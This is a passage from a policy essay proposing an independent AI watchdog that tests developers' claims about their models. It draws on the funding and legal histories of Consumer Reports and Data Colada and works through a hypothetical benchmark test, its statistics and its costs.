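Consumer Reports pays full retail price for the products it rates, sometimes through anonymous shoppers, and accepts no free samples or advertising. Consumer Reports' *Research & Testing* says the organization also sells data and advice to industry, including manufacturers, so it still earns some money from companies whose products it rates.

Cochrane bars funding from companies with a financial interest in its work but accepts government grants, which carry a different risk. Cochrane told its readers that its British review groups learned in August 2021 that their government funding would end in March 2023. According to a *Nature* article copied in the forum thread *News from Cochrane*, 19 of 52 review groups closed that month.

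An AI watchdog should refuse money from developers, their large investors and anyone who owns their shares. It could also limit each donor to a fifth of its income, so that it would survive losing one. Both limits would slow its start, because they could restrict gifts from large AI safety donors such as Moskovitz. The watchdog should also pay to use developers' models, which METR gets free.

### Legal cover

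Nobody sued CSICOP or its allies over a published test, but companies have sued Consumer Reports over several. In 1988 the magazine rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small sport utility vehicle, "not acceptable" because it tipped in tests of sharp turns. Suzuki sued in 1996, claiming that the magazine had rigged the tests. The car had repeatedly completed the course without tipping until an executive who was not a test driver drove it. The testers then changed the course to reproduce the tipping, and the car tipped again.

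In 2002 an appeals court ruled two to one that a jury could reasonably find that Consumer Reports had "sought to produce a predetermined result", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court revives Suzuki's claim against Consumer Reports* (2002). By the summer of 2003, Consumer Reports had spent $5 million to $6 million on its defense, and the trial had not begun. The two sides settled the next year. The Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case* reports that Suzuki received no money, but that Consumer Reports agreed people might have misunderstood what it meant by saying the car rolled over "easily".

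The testers had a legitimate safety reason to look for conditions in which the car would tip, just as AI testers have a reason to search for a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. But testers should disclose that they are searching for a failure and publish the number of attempts. *Suzuki case exposes vulnerability of reviews* (Tannenbaum, 2003) also describes a case that went better, in which a California court dismissed a light-bulb distributor's complaint because Consumer Reports had explained its test procedure and made no false statements.

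The three bloggers who run Data Colada relied on a similar principle. In 2023 Francesca Gino, then a professor at Harvard Business School, sued them and Harvard for $25 million after they described evidence of fraud in four papers she had co-authored. Gino denies misconduct. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2024), in *[116] Our (First?) Day In Court*, explained their defense that the data and analysis they had shown readers were facts, and that their conclusion that someone had altered the data was an opinion based on those facts.

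In September 2024, a federal judge dismissed Francesca Gino's defamation claims against Harvard and the Data Colada bloggers (Byrne, *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino's Defamation Claims Against Harvard & Data Colada*, 2024). The judge called the claims weak but refused to make Gino pay the bloggers' legal costs (Byrne, *Francesca Gino Wins A Round In Her Continuing Courtroom Drama*, 2025). Lawyers had estimated these costs at $50,000 to $600,000, and the bloggers' universities had at first agreed to pay only part. On GoFundMe, 3,462 donors gave $378,871 (*Support Data Colada's Legal Defense*).

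In November 2026 the judge rejected Gino's eight remaining claims, all against Harvard, without deciding whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). The case is still going because Gino has asked him to reconsider one of them (Chavez and Devine Guzmán 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

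A developer might also sue the watchdog for breaching its terms of service. The social media company X tried this against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts from the site for research. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* explains that the judge would not let X use a contract claim to avoid the high standard for defamation. One ruling gives limited protection, so the watchdog should still seek a safe harbor from each developer.

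It would also need libel insurance and a reserve of perhaps $600,000, the top of the range for legal costs in Data Colada's case. The reserve would pay to get a weak suit dismissed, but not for eight years of litigation against a company like Suzuki.

### A hypothetical claim from start to finish

Suppose a developer announces that its new model, already on sale, finishes 80 percent of day-long programming tasks. The developer and the results that follow are invented.

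The claim is almost impossible to disprove as it stands, because the developer could say of any bad result that the tasks were the wrong kind. The watchdog therefore writes a stricter version: given one attempt and no human help, the model completes at least 80 percent of tasks that take an experienced engineer six to ten hours, to a standard the software's maintainers would accept.

The watchdog sends this wording and a draft protocol to the developer, and asks which settings to use and what might excuse a poor score. The developer has ten working days to reply. If it wants to limit the claim to certain programming languages, the watchdog can agree and tell readers that the announcement had no such limit. If it doesn't reply, the watchdog publishes its letter and runs the test with the settings recommended to customers. Hyman and Honorton's agreement on telepathy experiments shows how useful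 cooperation can be, but a developer can't be allowed to prevent the test by staying silent.

Next the watchdog chooses 100 tasks from at least 50 private software projects, so that one unusual project can't decide the result. It decides that a score of 72 or lower will count against the claim. A pass mark of 80 would be unfair, because a model that really does finish 80 percent of tasks in the long run would score below 80 by chance 44 times in 100. That model would score 72 or lower only about 3 times in 100. A model with a true rate of 65 percent would do so about 94 times in 100, and one at 70 percent about 70 times, so the test will miss some modest exaggerations.

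The watchdog publishes the protocol but keeps the tasks and 20 spares secret. It also publishes a digital fingerprint of the task list, a short code that would no longer match the list if anyone altered a task. An auditor with the list can later confirm that nobody swapped hard tasks for easy ones.

Testers buy access through ordinary accounts. They run all the tasks once with the settings the developer recommended and once with the settings an ordinary customer would get. The first run decides the verdict. They repeat a task only if something named in the protocol goes wrong, such as a server failure. Engineers have already done each task to find out how long it takes. The reviewers see the engineers' solutions mixed with the model's, without labels, so they can't favor either.

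The model finishes 70 of the 100 tasks, which counts against the claim, and the watchdog sends the developer a draft of its report. Within seven days, the developer points out that four of the failed tasks depended on software that was no longer available. The developer has no reason to mention faulty tasks that the model passed, so the watchdog checks all 100 for the same problem and finds two more, both among the passes. It replaces all six with the first six spares on its list, and the model finishes five of the replacements, bringing its score to 73.

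The result no longer counts against the claim but doesn't confirm it. Allowing for chance, the model's true rate is probably between 64 and 82 percent. With an ordinary customer's settings, the model finishes only 58 tasks. The report gives both scores, the developer's reply and the reason for replacing six tasks. If the watchdog had published before asking for a reply, it would have wrongly announced that the model had failed.

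The verdict expires after six months, or sooner if the developer replaces the model. The report then stays online with a notice that it describes an old version. The watchdog could also restrict the use of its name and findings in advertising, as Consumer Reports has done since 1936. Otherwise the developer might keep quoting the 73 long after the verdict expires.

### What the investigation would cost

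No published budget covers an investigation of exactly this kind, but a few published figures allow a rough estimate. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took 27.5 person-weeks. Data Colada's investigation of the four Gino papers took more than 1,000 hours, or about 25 person-weeks. AVERI's fund-raising target works out at about $460,000 per person per year, including overheads. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed $300 per problem in their mathematics test, which is a possible guide to computing costs.

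| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, testing, reviewing and writing | 27.5 weeks of one person's work | $243,000 |
| Timing engineers on 100 tasks | 8 hours each, or 20 weeks | $177,000 |
| Computing | 100 tasks, two runs, $300 each | $60,000 |
| Total | | $480,000 |

The total could be too low, because a careful tester would want more than one engineer to try each task, and the spare tasks need timing too. Even so, it is about 160 times what Consumer Reports spends on an average product, if its figures of $30 million and 10,000 products are a fair guide. The $7.5 million that AVERI had raised by its launch would pay for about fifteen such investigations.

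Most of the estimate is for people and only an eighth is for computing, so refusing free credits from developers would be a fairly cheap way to stay independent. Once the tasks exist, the watchdog could test several developers' models in the same week and pay only for the extra computing and reviewing. It would have to test them promptly, because each developer can see the tasks once a tester has sent them to its servers.

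A team of five would need nine or ten weeks for the whole job, and the model might be out of date by then. The watchdog should therefore time its engineers on the tasks before anyone makes a claim that those tasks could test.

### Would it be worth having?

Staff at existing evaluators could object that a new group would duplicate their work. The watchdog would reduce duplication by looking for an adequate test by someone else before running its own. If it found one, it would only need to review that test. But it would still compete with METR and Epoch AI for donors and skilled staff. If either agreed to follow claims from announcement to verdict under similar rules, giving that group the $480,000 would probably be better than starting a new organization.

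A second objection is that an outsider without access can judge only minor claims. The watchdog could still judge a claim about a day's programming, which matters to a company deciding whether to hire engineers. But it could not verify how fast a developer's research was going or how safe its unreleased models were, and no rule about votes or donors would change that.

An AI watchdog could partly remedy this by taking a suspicious result to a regulator or an embedded assessor, as the bloggers in the Gino case took what they had found to Harvard before publishing. Harvard spent a year and a half investigating, with access to files the bloggers had never seen. The watchdog could not make a regulator or assessor investigate, and an assessor might need the developer's permission to publish the findings.

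The watchdog's verdicts should be only advisory, because the public would not have elected it. The public did not elect Consumer Reports or Data Colada either, and anyone is free to ignore them, but the fall in car-seat prices shows that an unelected organization can cost companies money even when it is wrong. Holding elections, publishing data and correcting errors promptly would make an AI watchdog easier to hold to account, but its voters would be specialists. If a government wanted to require a passing score before a model could be sold, it should give that power to a body that answers to voters and the courts.
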